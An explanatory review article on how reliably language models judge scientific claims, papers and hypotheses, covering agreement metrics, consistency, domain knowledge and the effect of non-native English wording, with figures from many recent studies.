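# Language models as judges of scientific claims: how reliability varies with the field and with non-native English

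## What it means for a language model to judge science

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to produce text. Researchers now use such models to assess science as well as to write about it. They may use a model to judge whether a claim is true, whether a study supports a sentence that cites it, how good a manuscript is, or whether an idea deserves an experiment. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice as using a model to evaluate something against rules, criteria or preferences fixed beforehand. A model in this role is a judge model. Its output is a verdict, which can be a score, a yes or no, a preference between two candidates, or a choice from a longer list. The AAAI-26 conference has already run AI reviewers on all 22,977 submissions to its main track, according to *On the limits and opportunities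 of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

A language model's verdict on scientific work might depend on the model's knowledge of the field and the writer's proficiency in English. Measuring either effect requires knowing what task the model had and what counted as a right answer.

### Four tasks

In the simplest task, the model sees only a claim and has to judge it from memory. The correct answer is a fact that someone must have established independently of the model. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, built an unusually reliable answer key by computing the answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells (a newer alternative to silicon) from 45,441 device records. Judge models then graded 4,530 answers that another model had written. In one condition, the judges saw only the question and the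 answer.

Checking a claim against evidence is a different task, because the model should set aside what it already knows. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) follows the usual set-up. It instructed three small open models to use only the supplied sentences, pay attention to units and qualifiers, and answer "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". The right answer is the label a person chose after reading the evidence. Because that label describes how the evidence bears on the claim, a claim labelled "refuted" is not necessarily false. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), "refuted" means that the evidence gives no reason to accept the claim, either because it contradicts the claim or because it offers no substantive support. A separate label, "uncertain", covers evidence that addresses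 the claim without settling it.

How well models judge scientific claims depends heavily on the material. *SciTrue* (2026), an entry in a claim-checking contest, reached a pair-accuracy of 96.2 on the development set with a group of models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 trickier claims, all of them false, that each cited a real study and misrepresented it. Expert fact-checkers' verdicts served as the answer key. In its best setting, Qwen3-32B called 77% of the claims incorrect, GPT-5 75% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 45%.

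To score a paper, a judge model reads the whole manuscript and returns a review with a number or a recommendation. Most studies compare that output with expert scores or with the committee's decision. Kim and colleagues object that two reviews can make the same recommendation but raise entirely different problems, some of them imaginary. They had 45 scientists rate the correctness, significance and evidence of 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. When the three criteria were combined, a reviewing agent built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer.

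An untested hypothesis can't yet be checked against fact, so expert opinion is used instead. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists who had recently posted preprints to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea. Bao and colleagues call such judgement one form of evidence, alongside adoption, empirical tests and long-run impact. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) uses a different standard, based on which of several candidate hypotheses experts actually pursued. Neither standard establishes that a hypothesis is true, so a model that meets one has only been shown to agree with the preferences of experts in the field.

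### Ten claims, several measures

The table lists ten invented claims from one field, three of them true. Experts and a judge model each score how convincing every claim is, from 0 to 100. The last two columns show the model's verdicts if it accepts claims it scores at 50 or above, and if it accepts only those it scores at 80 or above.

| Claim | Truth | Expert score | Judge score | Verdict, cut at 50 | Verdict, cut at 80 |
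|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 95 | 96 | accept | accept |
| B | true | 90 | 90 | accept | accept |
| C | true | 80 | 82 | accept | accept |
| D | false | 45 | 84 | accept | accept |
| E | false | 40 | 78 | accept | reject |
| F | false | 30 | 75 | accept | reject |
| G | false | 25 | 62 | accept | reject |
| H | false | 15 | 70 | accept | reject |
| I | false | 10 | 45 | reject | reject |
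| J | false | 5 | 40 | reject | reject |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. With the cutoff at 50, the judge gets five out of ten right. Rejecting every claim unread would get seven right, because seven of the claims are false. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a judge when false claims outnumber true ones.

Agreement beyond chance corrects for this. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, for which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the formula

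κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if verdicts and truth had nothing to do with each other. The judge accepts 80% of the claims and 30% are true, so p_e is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.62, or about 0.19. The rule that rejects everything has a kappa of exactly 0.

The judge's main problem is its threshold, meaning how favourable its impression must be before it accepts a claim. Raising the threshold to 80 increases accuracy to 90% and kappa to 0.78, although the scores stay the same. Changing the threshold cannot fix the order of C and D, where a false claim scores higher than a true one. That order depends on sensitivity, which is how well the scores separate true claims from false ones regardless of the threshold. The judge scores the true claim higher in 20 of the 21 possible pairs of a true and a false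 claim. (In medicine, "sensitivity" has a narrower meaning, the share of true cases caught.) The distinction between threshold and sensitivity comes from signal detection theory. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applies it to language models and points out that common measures of calibration mix the two.

Rank correlation measures only whether the judge and the experts put the claims in the same order. One version, Kendall's tau, takes every possible pair of claims, subtracts the number the judge puts in the wrong order from the number it puts in the experts' order, and divides by the total number of pairs. Here 43 of 45 pairs are in the experts' order, so tau is 41/45, or 0.91. Yet the judge's scores average 72 and the experts' 44. Tau ignores the size of the scores, so a judge can inflate them all without lowering tau if the order stays the same. Such a judge is useful for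 choosing which claims to read first, but its scores are misleading when deciding which to believe.

Real judges show the same patterns. In the perovskite study, Claude Opus 5.5 saw only the question and answer and agreed with the key on 84.9% of answers. But only 20.4% of the answers were correct, so rejecting every answer would have scored 79.6%. The model's kappa was 0.557, and it rose to 0.982 when the model was also given the key. Norman and colleagues found raw agreement well above kappa in all 21 judges they tested on general chat and reasoning benchmarks. On one of these benchmarks, agreement was about 85% but kappa was near 0.48, though part of that gap is probably due to ties, which the raw figure leaves out.

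An accurate average can also hide a judge's errors on individual answers. Given retrieved passages instead of the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 20.8% of the answers correct, almost exactly the true figure. But it rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out because there were far more wrong answers. It still ranked the six systems that had produced the answers almost correctly, swapping only one neighbouring pair (tau 0.87). Qwen3-8B, judging without the key or passages, gave first place to the system that was right only 4.2% of the time.

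Scores from different judges are not interchangeable. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had six models review rewritten versions of the same 504 conference papers on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.5 gave them 3.6 on average and Qwen3 VL gave them 8.0, so an acceptance threshold of 4.5 would be severe with GPT-5.5 and have almost no effect with Qwen3 VL. Clustered scores are harder to correct than inflated ones. The three models that Bao and colleagues prompted as judges, all from 2025, placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, and none of them correlated with the experts above 0.35 on any dimension. Explicitly encouraging the models to use the extremes widened the spread by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale.

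### Consistency and correctness

The same judge can return different verdicts on the same text, because models usually pick their words with some randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to recover, with 95% probability, the verdict that 50 runs would give. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review ten papers ten times. The typical spread (standard deviation) of scores for a single paper ranged from 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 to 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. So if two wordings of a paper are scored once each and differ by half a point, that isn't enough to show that the wording affected the score.

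Averaging a language model's judgments over many runs reduces only random error. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, borrow from measurement theory the distinction between random errors, which make an instrument unreliable, and systematic errors, which make it invalid. Averaging leaves the systematic errors in place, so a biased result can look precise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this in essay marking, where each judge was biased in its own direction and repeated runs only made the biased estimate more precise.

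Some of the models that give the most consistent verdicts are among the worst judges. With a detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict in all three runs on each of the 84 misleading claims of Ghafoor and colleagues, but failed to call most of them incorrect. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran several times, scoring 0.992 where 1 is perfect. It also favoured answers in one position on the page, which won about 69% of comparisons when it should have won half.

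### How well people do

When a judge model disagrees with a review committee, either may be wrong. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how often its committees agree by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two of them independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that 166 papers completed the process in 2014. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they split on the other 43, so each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report similar results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*: 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of all papers, compared with 35.1% if acceptance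 were random. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was roughly 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second.

To explain the disagreement between reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a part reflecting how generous the reviewer is in general, and a part specific to that reviewer and paper. After they removed general generosity, about half the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share. The scores had no detectable relation to citations seven years later for accepted papers but had some for rejected papers, which suggests that reviewers recognise weak work better than they rank good work.

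This limits what any comparison with human decisions can show. In tests by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 71% of the time. Some of the shortfall from 100% comes from the model's errors and some from decisions that a second committee would have reversed, but the share due to each can't be determined from this figure alone.

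More agreement between reviewers is not always better. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers by counting references, which would agree perfectly but be wrong. Disagreement can also keep one type of paper from being wrongly rejected everywhere. Judge models offer less of that protection because their criticisms are more alike. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

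### Expertise, wording and invariance

A model's domain expertise is how accurately it answers questions and spots errors in a given field, measured on tests separate from its judging. Without separate tests, it would be circular to blame a model's poor judging of chemistry on a lack of expertise, because the poor judging would be the only evidence of that lack. One reason to expect expertise to matter is that Kim and colleagues found that a limited grasp of a subfield's methods was one of three weaknesses behind most of the incorrect criticisms that AI reviewers made. The perovskite result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude Opus 5.5 could grade well once it had the key. It had lacked the number, a median of several hundred papers that no human chemist knows from memory either.

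Non-native wording is English with features typical of people who learned it as a second language, though it need not contain errors. Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe it as having less varied vocabulary and sentence structure, fewer stock academic phrases, and fewer ways to express degrees of certainty. One of their native-style sentences begins "Systematically investigating such effects is no straightforward matter", and the non-native version begins "To study such effects in a systematic way is difficult". Both are correct and mean the same thing. Human reviewers may also mark down non-native wording.

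A judge is invariant to wording if its verdict stays the same when only the wording changes. Testing this requires a content-preserving rewrite, a new version that someone has checked to make sure the scientific content is unchanged. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that always gives the same verdict would pass this test, so they also tested whether verdicts change when the claim does. Seven mostly small models judged whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. With thresholds set so that every judge was at least 90% invariant, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits on average, but changed after only 31.9% of edits that made the claim say more. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that made the claim say more. Larger models may well do better, but testing invariance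 alone would not show whether they do.

It is hard to decide which edits are harmless, especially those that add or remove hedges (words such as "may" and "suggests"). Chen and colleagues count removing a hedge as a change of content, and in 48 of 58 cases most of their human readers agreed that the edited sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat hedging across a whole paper as style, and instructed the rewriting model to keep the scope and evidence of every claim fixed. If a judge gives the more hedged version a lower score, it may be responding correctly to a weaker claim under the first view, but under the second the score should not have changed.

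## How a model's knowledge of a field limits its verdicts on claims

Physicists once reported that the nucleus of niobium-86, a radioactive isotope, has a long-lived excited state with a half-life of about 56.3 seconds, but later work showed that no such state exists. A judge model given only the original claim has to recall this history, compare the claim with it, weigh any evidence supplied, and turn the result into a verdict. These four steps are useful for sorting errors, though the model's computation need not follow them in order.

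*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* uses a test set of 718 claims, including the niobium claim, with answers taken from expert-maintained databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. Another claim is that the protein CSK directly activates the protein SRC. CSK actually inhibits SRC, so a model that has learned only that the two interact could easily accept the claim.

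### Where missing knowledge enters

Recall can fail even for facts that received wide publicity. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models, working offline, about 161 prominent articles that journals had retracted well before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. Wrong answers usually cited the absence of any mention of retraction in the title and abstract, which suggests that the models relied on the supplied text and made little use of what they had learned. They had learned something about retractions, because they wrongly called only about 0.1% of ordinary articles retracted. A model with web access could look up the answer.

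Sometimes a claim doesn't make clear what it is about. Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking*, used GPT-4 to extract 7,033 claims from papers on language technology. One is that a certain technique does not solve the problem of collecting paired sentences, but the claim omits that the paper is about correcting Japanese particles. The open models they tested, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were consistently more accurate when the claim included the missing context. Some errors that look like ignorance of a field therefore come from uncertainty about what the claim refers to.

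Comparison also takes knowledge, because the judge has to recognise that two names refer to the same protein, or that two different numbers give the same quantity in different units. If the scientific content doesn't settle the verdict, other features of the text may decide it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists several that earlier studies found to sway judge models, including length, tidy formatting and the absence of phrases about how certain the writer is.

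A model that is given evidence needs to recall less, but it must still know whether a method could have detected the effect in question and whether it matters that an abstract leaves out a point. In the last step, it needs some sense of how much a given fault matters in the field. A misplaced minus sign, for example, may be a harmless misprint or may invalidate a proof.

### Judging from memory

*Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, by Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues, compares models with people on MSVEC2, a test set of 138 scientific claims from fact-checking sites and science news. Slightly more than half of the claims were true. Five models and 23 college students first judged each claim as true or false without sources. The table gives the share of true claims each accepted and the share of false claims each rejected.

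| Judge | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 71% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 91% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 92% | 88% |
| GPT-o1 | 81% | 61% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 68% | 93% |

Every model beat the students, but the students were not experts. About 70% of them studied engineering, while 44% of the claims were about health. The models may also have read the fact-checkers' verdicts during training, which would make these claims easier for them to judge than claims from an unpublished manuscript. Only seven claims were about physics and five about space, too few to show how the models' accuracy varied by field.

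GPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models built to reason at length before answering, were less accurate than GPT-3.5, an older model. Much of the difference seems to come from their thresholds for accepting a claim. GPT-o1 rejected nearly every false claim but also 39% of the true ones, and 98% of the claims it accepted were true. A user who wants a short list of safe claims might therefore prefer GPT-o1 to GPT-4o, unless they also need to avoid dismissing sound work.

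A simple way to combine the two columns is to subtract the share of false claims accepted from the share of true claims accepted. The result is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. From the table, J is 0.80 for GPT-4o, 0.60 for GPT-o1 and 0.41 for the students. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why J matters when people use a judge to measure how often some system is right. Suppose that a share θ of the system's answers is correct, and that the judge accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The judge will then report a success rate of

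p = θa + (1 − θ)b

and J is a − b. Take a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, so J is 0.2. It will report 80% for a system that is right half the time and 82% for one that is right 60% of the time. The real difference of ten points has shrunk to two. If a and b are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

But dividing by 0.2 makes any error in p five times as large.

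Fiedler measured J for two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, as they graded two smaller models' answers to exam questions in mathematics and biology. J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology. The lowest value, for Mistral Large grading Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the same judge reached 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's biology answers. A judge's quality in a field therefore also depends on which model's answers it grades. In one comparison, using the same correction for both answering models made the better one look worse, with apparent confidence.

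A judge's low J in biology may be due to more persuasive wrong answers rather than poor knowledge of the field. The clearest test would compare one judge's grading of questions it can answer with its grading of questions it can't. Evidence from professional fields is suggestive at best. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B on the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals body. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%, and a model's grading of the written work differed substantially from the examiners'. Weak knowledge and poor grading occurred together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

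Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists which of two model-written answers was better, using 25 questions per field. The dietitians' overall preference matched the judge model's 68% of the time, and the psychologists' matched 64%. If preferences were evenly split between the two answers, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa only about 0.36 for dietitians and 0.28 for psychologists. These results are for 2024 models, and a preference between two pieces of advice partly reflects professional style.

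Szymanski and colleagues also tried telling the judge to act as an expert. This instruction might help a model make better use of what it has learned, or write more like a professional, but it can't supply facts about dietetics or psychology that the model lacks.

### What a reference changes

A judge that has the correct answer can compare against it instead of having to recall it, which is why the answer key helped Claude Opus 5.5 so much in the perovskite study. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a finding by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. This is what one would expect if judges rely on how plausible an answer sounds when they don't know whether it is correct.

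But relying on a reference answer also causes errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found that judges given only a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. For instance, a reference may list only three of a question's five right answers. Averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all have the same incomplete list.

A model checking a research claim can usually consult relevant papers but not an answer key. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* tests how much such papers help, using 406 claims about interactions between proteins. From memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with expert databases on about 55% of the claims. Agreement was 60.3% when the model had one abstract chosen by experts, but 52.2%, slightly worse than with no evidence, when it had five abstracts from an automatic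 search. The model called too many claims refuted because it treated a lack of explicit support in the abstracts as evidence against the claim.

Some of this disagreement arises because the databases record what the literature as a whole supports, which a single abstract may not reflect. Agreement rose to between 78% and 80% when the same model worked inside a system that searched repeatedly, kept a record of the relevant facts and decided when it had enough. Too little evidence had been the main limit on the verdicts, and better searching made up for much of what the model couldn't recall.

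Models can misjudge how a paper bears on a claim even when they are given the right paper. In the second half of their study, Curtis and colleagues gave the models and students an abstract with each claim and asked whether it supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information. Without worked examples, GPT-3.5 recognised 96% of the supporting abstracts, but only 48% of the abstracts it called supporting were correctly labelled. GPT-o1 was right 95% of the time when it called an abstract supporting, but it missed more than half of the supporting abstracts.

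Refuting abstracts were the hardest for nearly everyone. The students scored 0.53 and the models between 0.43 and 0.61 on F1, the usual measure, which is high only if a judge finds most of the refuting abstracts and raises few false alarms. GPT-4o rose from 0.55 to 0.74 when the prompt included one worked example and an instruction to find the relevant statement before deciding. The test contained only about 25 refuting abstracts, so these figures are imprecise. Still, the prompt helped a lot without adding any knowledge of the subject, so ignorance was probably not the only problem.

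### Guessing when knowledge runs out

A model that lacks the knowledge to judge a claim can guess or, if the test allows it, answer "uncertain". *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* allowed that answer. On 85 claims about atomic nuclei, judged from memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" 95% of the time and was right on the other 5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "uncertain" 7% of the time, and was right on 31% of the claims and wrong on 62%. The builders of the test set had removed nuclear claims that a model could answer from memory, so these figures understate the models' knowledge of nuclear physics, but they do show how each model responds when it lacks the knowledge to judge a claim.

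Gemini looks better by the share of correct verdicts, but Claude looks better if wrong verdicts do serious harm. A wrong verdict is probably worse than no verdict for a researcher deciding whether to build on a result.

Supplying evidence can also turn an "uncertain" verdict into a wrong one. With five retrieved abstracts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" on only 32% of the nuclear claims. Its correct verdicts rose from 5% to 13%, but its wrong ones rose from almost none to 55%. The abstracts apparently led the model to give definite verdicts even though they didn't settle the question. They helped much more on claims about planets orbiting other stars, where correct verdicts rose from 7% to 36% and wrong ones only from about 4% to 9%.

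The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing on a larger scale. Its benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), has 6,000 factual questions and allows a model to decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of declining, among those it fails to answer correctly. As The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains, a high rate indicates overconfidence, not ignorance. If two models each answered 70% of the questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% would give wrong answers to about 18% of all questions, and one with a rate of 4% to about 1%.

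Those two rates are real figures from late 2026. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A year earlier, The Decoder gave 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4, and Artificial Analysis (2025) gave 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Models have improved but still guess, and the rates for strong models released within weeks of each other still differ more than tenfold.

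Model rankings also vary by field. The benchmark covers business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. For its overall index, Artificial Analysis rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. In November 2025 it ranked Grok 4 first in health and in science, GPT-5.1 first in business, and Claude 4.1 Opus first in the other three domains. A model that ranks first overall may therefore be a poor choice of judge for a particular subject.

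It's uncertain how well these rates predict a model's behaviour as a judge. A model has to produce a fact to answer an open question, but only has to choose a label to give a verdict. Many judging prompts also allow only "true" or "false", so a model must pick one even when it is uncertain, as GPT-o1 did when it rejected so many true claims.

### Noticing an error and scoring it

A judge that finds something wrong with a paper must also reflect it in the score. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, tested whether Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 do this, using 60 machine-learning papers posted after the models' training data ended. They changed five numbers in the text of each paper, usually by 2 to 4 points, so that each contradicted a correct value elsewhere in the paper. In other versions, they deleted the five numbers or removed the whole experiments section and every table.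 The models then reviewed the papers and estimated each one's percentile among submissions.

| Reviewer | Reviews quoting a wrong number | Drop for five wrong numbers | Drop for no experiments or tables | Average gap between two reviews of the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 91 of 98 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 92 of 100 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 98 of 100 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

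Over 90% of reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points. For Haiku and Sonnet, this drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

The count includes wrong numbers quoted in a review's summary, where a reviewer could repeat an impressive result without noticing that it is wrong. In a pilot test, Nguyen and Bagci showed judges the original and the altered paper side by side. The judges preferred the original in 88% to 94% of pairs, and their explanations show that they compared the versions and checked the arithmetic. So models of this kind can detect such errors, at least when they have the original for comparison.

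The small changes in score could also be reasonable. If a paper had five small slips in the text but the right values in its tables, human reviewers might only request corrections. None took part in the study, so it provides no benchmark for the proper deduction. The papers without experiments are stronger evidence that the scores are insensitive. An empirical paper's score should fall a long way when all its evidence is removed, but Haiku scored such papers the same as the originals, and even Opus took off only about 6 points. We therefore can't infer much from a small drop about how serious a model considers an error. This insensitivity also made the planned main comparison, between wrong and deleted numbers, inconclusive, because it required a drop of at least 10 points for the papers without evidence and no model came close.

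In one experiment, a writing agent revised 24 papers with planted errors. About three errors per paper remained when nothing checked the agent's numbers, and none remained when a program recomputed every number from the raw data after each edit. A new reviewer gave both sets of papers the same average score, 27.0. Recomputing a paper's numbers is therefore a better way to check them than reading the score.

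Finding contradictions between a paper's text and its tables requires little knowledge of the field. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a wider range of errors in papers from eight subjects. The best system they tested used GPT-5.5 to read each paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. It caught 71.6% of the errors in 24 papers, compared with 59.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed each paper in one go.

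The system caught 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis, 83.3% of false claims and 70.0% of broken steps in reasoning, but only 47.3% of local changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a wrong index. The low figure for local changes probably reflects a lack of careful checking more than a lack of expertise. Some of the planted changes may not have been errors, since a manual check of 40 confirmed only 33 as valid.

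The share of errors that the same system caught also varied widely by field: 91.8% in econometrics, 84.7% in machine learning, 71.3% in genomics, 62.1% in mathematics and 45.7% in computational complexity (the theory of how hard problems are to compute). Each field had only three papers, and the mix of errors varied, because reasoning errors appeared only in papers with proofs and experimental errors only in empirical papers. Differences in error type can't explain the gap between mathematics and complexity theory, though, because both had the same types. When GPT-5.5 read each paper in one go, it caught 79.3% of the errors in mathematics and 33.7% in complexity theory. Complexity theory was also the hardest field for four cheaper models on the full set of 74 papers. The weakness in complexity theory therefore looks real, but the ranking of the other fields is less certain.

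A high detection rate means little if the judge also raises many false alarms. After the test on retractions, Thelwall asked the same three open models whether published articles in eight journals contained "clear errors" of method, and told them not to mention errors they were unsure about. Gemma 3 27B reported clear errors in 97% to 100% of articles, depending on the journal. GPT OSS 120B did so in 58% to 95% and DeepSeek R1 70B in 58% to 86%. Both had their lowest rate in a humanities journal. A manual check of 30 articles found that some of the reported errors didn't exist and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two were plausibly serious, and those were too complex to be sure about.

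These open models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, but stronger models raise false alarms too. Nguyen and colleagues released a public version of their review system that used Claude Opus 4.6, and users voted against 283 of its comments. About 39% of those comments objected to something that wasn't a problem. Few users voted, so the overall rate of false alarms is unknown.

False alarms could also make it reasonable for a score to respond weakly to reported errors. If a judge reports a "clear error" in almost every article, readers learn almost nothing from such a report about how one article compares with the rest. To be useful, the judge would have to separate serious errors from trivial and imaginary ones, and knowledge of the field matters most for that task.

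### Appraising papers in an expert's field

Models sometimes match experts on demanding specialist work. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) examined whether a virus related to one that causes mammary tumours in mice might also cause breast cancer in people. Four models and seven specialists, three per study, appraised 24 studies by filling in a detailed questionnaire on, for example, how reliable each study was and which criteria for a cancer-causing microbe it met.

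Adding GPT-5 or the much smaller GPT-5 Nano to the panel of experts left overall agreement unchanged, while adding Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it. Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently rated the studies more favourably than the experts did, and both Gemini models too often concluded that a study met the criteria.

The comparison found no detectable difference between GPT-5 and the experts, but this doesn't prove that they are equally skilled. Half of the pairs in each mixed panel were still pairs of experts, which makes a model's departures from expert judgment harder to see. The result for GPT-5 is still informative because the comparison was sensitive enough to detect the Gemini models' leniency.

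The task was much easier for the models than judging a claim on its own. They had the full text of each paper, definitions of the criteria and a long series of specific questions, which supplied much of what an expert would otherwise have to remember. That may be why GPT-5 Nano did as well as GPT-5, although a smaller model normally knows fewer facts. If so, a well-designed questionnaire can make up for some missing expertise, and would be a better use of effort than an expert persona.

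The models were weak at evaluating methods and finding contradictions within a paper. They sometimes failed to comment on sample size and were less likely than the experts to mention possible errors or missing information. The experts' answers overlapped least on questions about methods, because each expert noticed different strengths and limitations. The models' written answers resembled one another more than the experts' did, so consulting a second model would probably add less than consulting a second expert.

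## How non-native wording changes the verdict on a single claim

Suppose that researchers gave a drug to 40 patients and nobody's blood pressure fell. The table gives the finding in four wordings.

| | Wording | Compared with version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drug did not lower blood pressure in any of the patients. | Original |
| 2 | The drug did not make blood pressure lower in any of the patients. | Same meaning, easy to understand |
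| 3 | The drug did not lower blood pressure in none of the patients. | Same intended meaning, easy to misread |
| 4 | Drug does not lower blood pressure in patients. | Broader meaning |

A judge model that has the trial's results should label the first two versions supported. Version 3 means the same as those two to a writer whose first language uses double negatives, as Russian and Spanish do. But its literal meaning in English is that the drug worked in at least some patients, so a judge that reads it literally will label the claim refuted.

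Version 4 drops the articles and the past tense, so it reads as a general claim about patients, which a sample of 40 can't establish. If the judge still calls it supported, it may have inferred the intended meaning or missed that the claim is now broader, and the verdict doesn't show which. A judge with the whole paper could check the sample, but a judge given one sentence often has only the wording to use. Invariance is therefore the right standard for versions 2 and 3 but a doubtful one for version 4.

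### Findings that read as general laws

"Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models read such sentences. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals and wrote each one as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Raters scored the sentences on five-point scales for how broadly the finding applied and how credible it was. The raters were 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees (mostly in psychology or biomedicine), and 50 separate runs each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

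Across all raters, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics for breadth but 0.05 points higher for credibility. The groups also rated the generics differently. The table shows how far each group's ratings were from those of laypeople.

| Group | Breadth | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
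| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Tense affected specialists' ratings more than laypeople's, and the models' ratings less. Changing a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of breadth by 0.49 points more than laypeople's. The reduction was smaller than laypeople's by 0.20 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge with this lower sensitivity to tense would probably rate versions 1 and 4 of the blood-pressure claim similarly. That would help a writer who left out the past tense by accident, but an overgeneralised claim would also go undetected.

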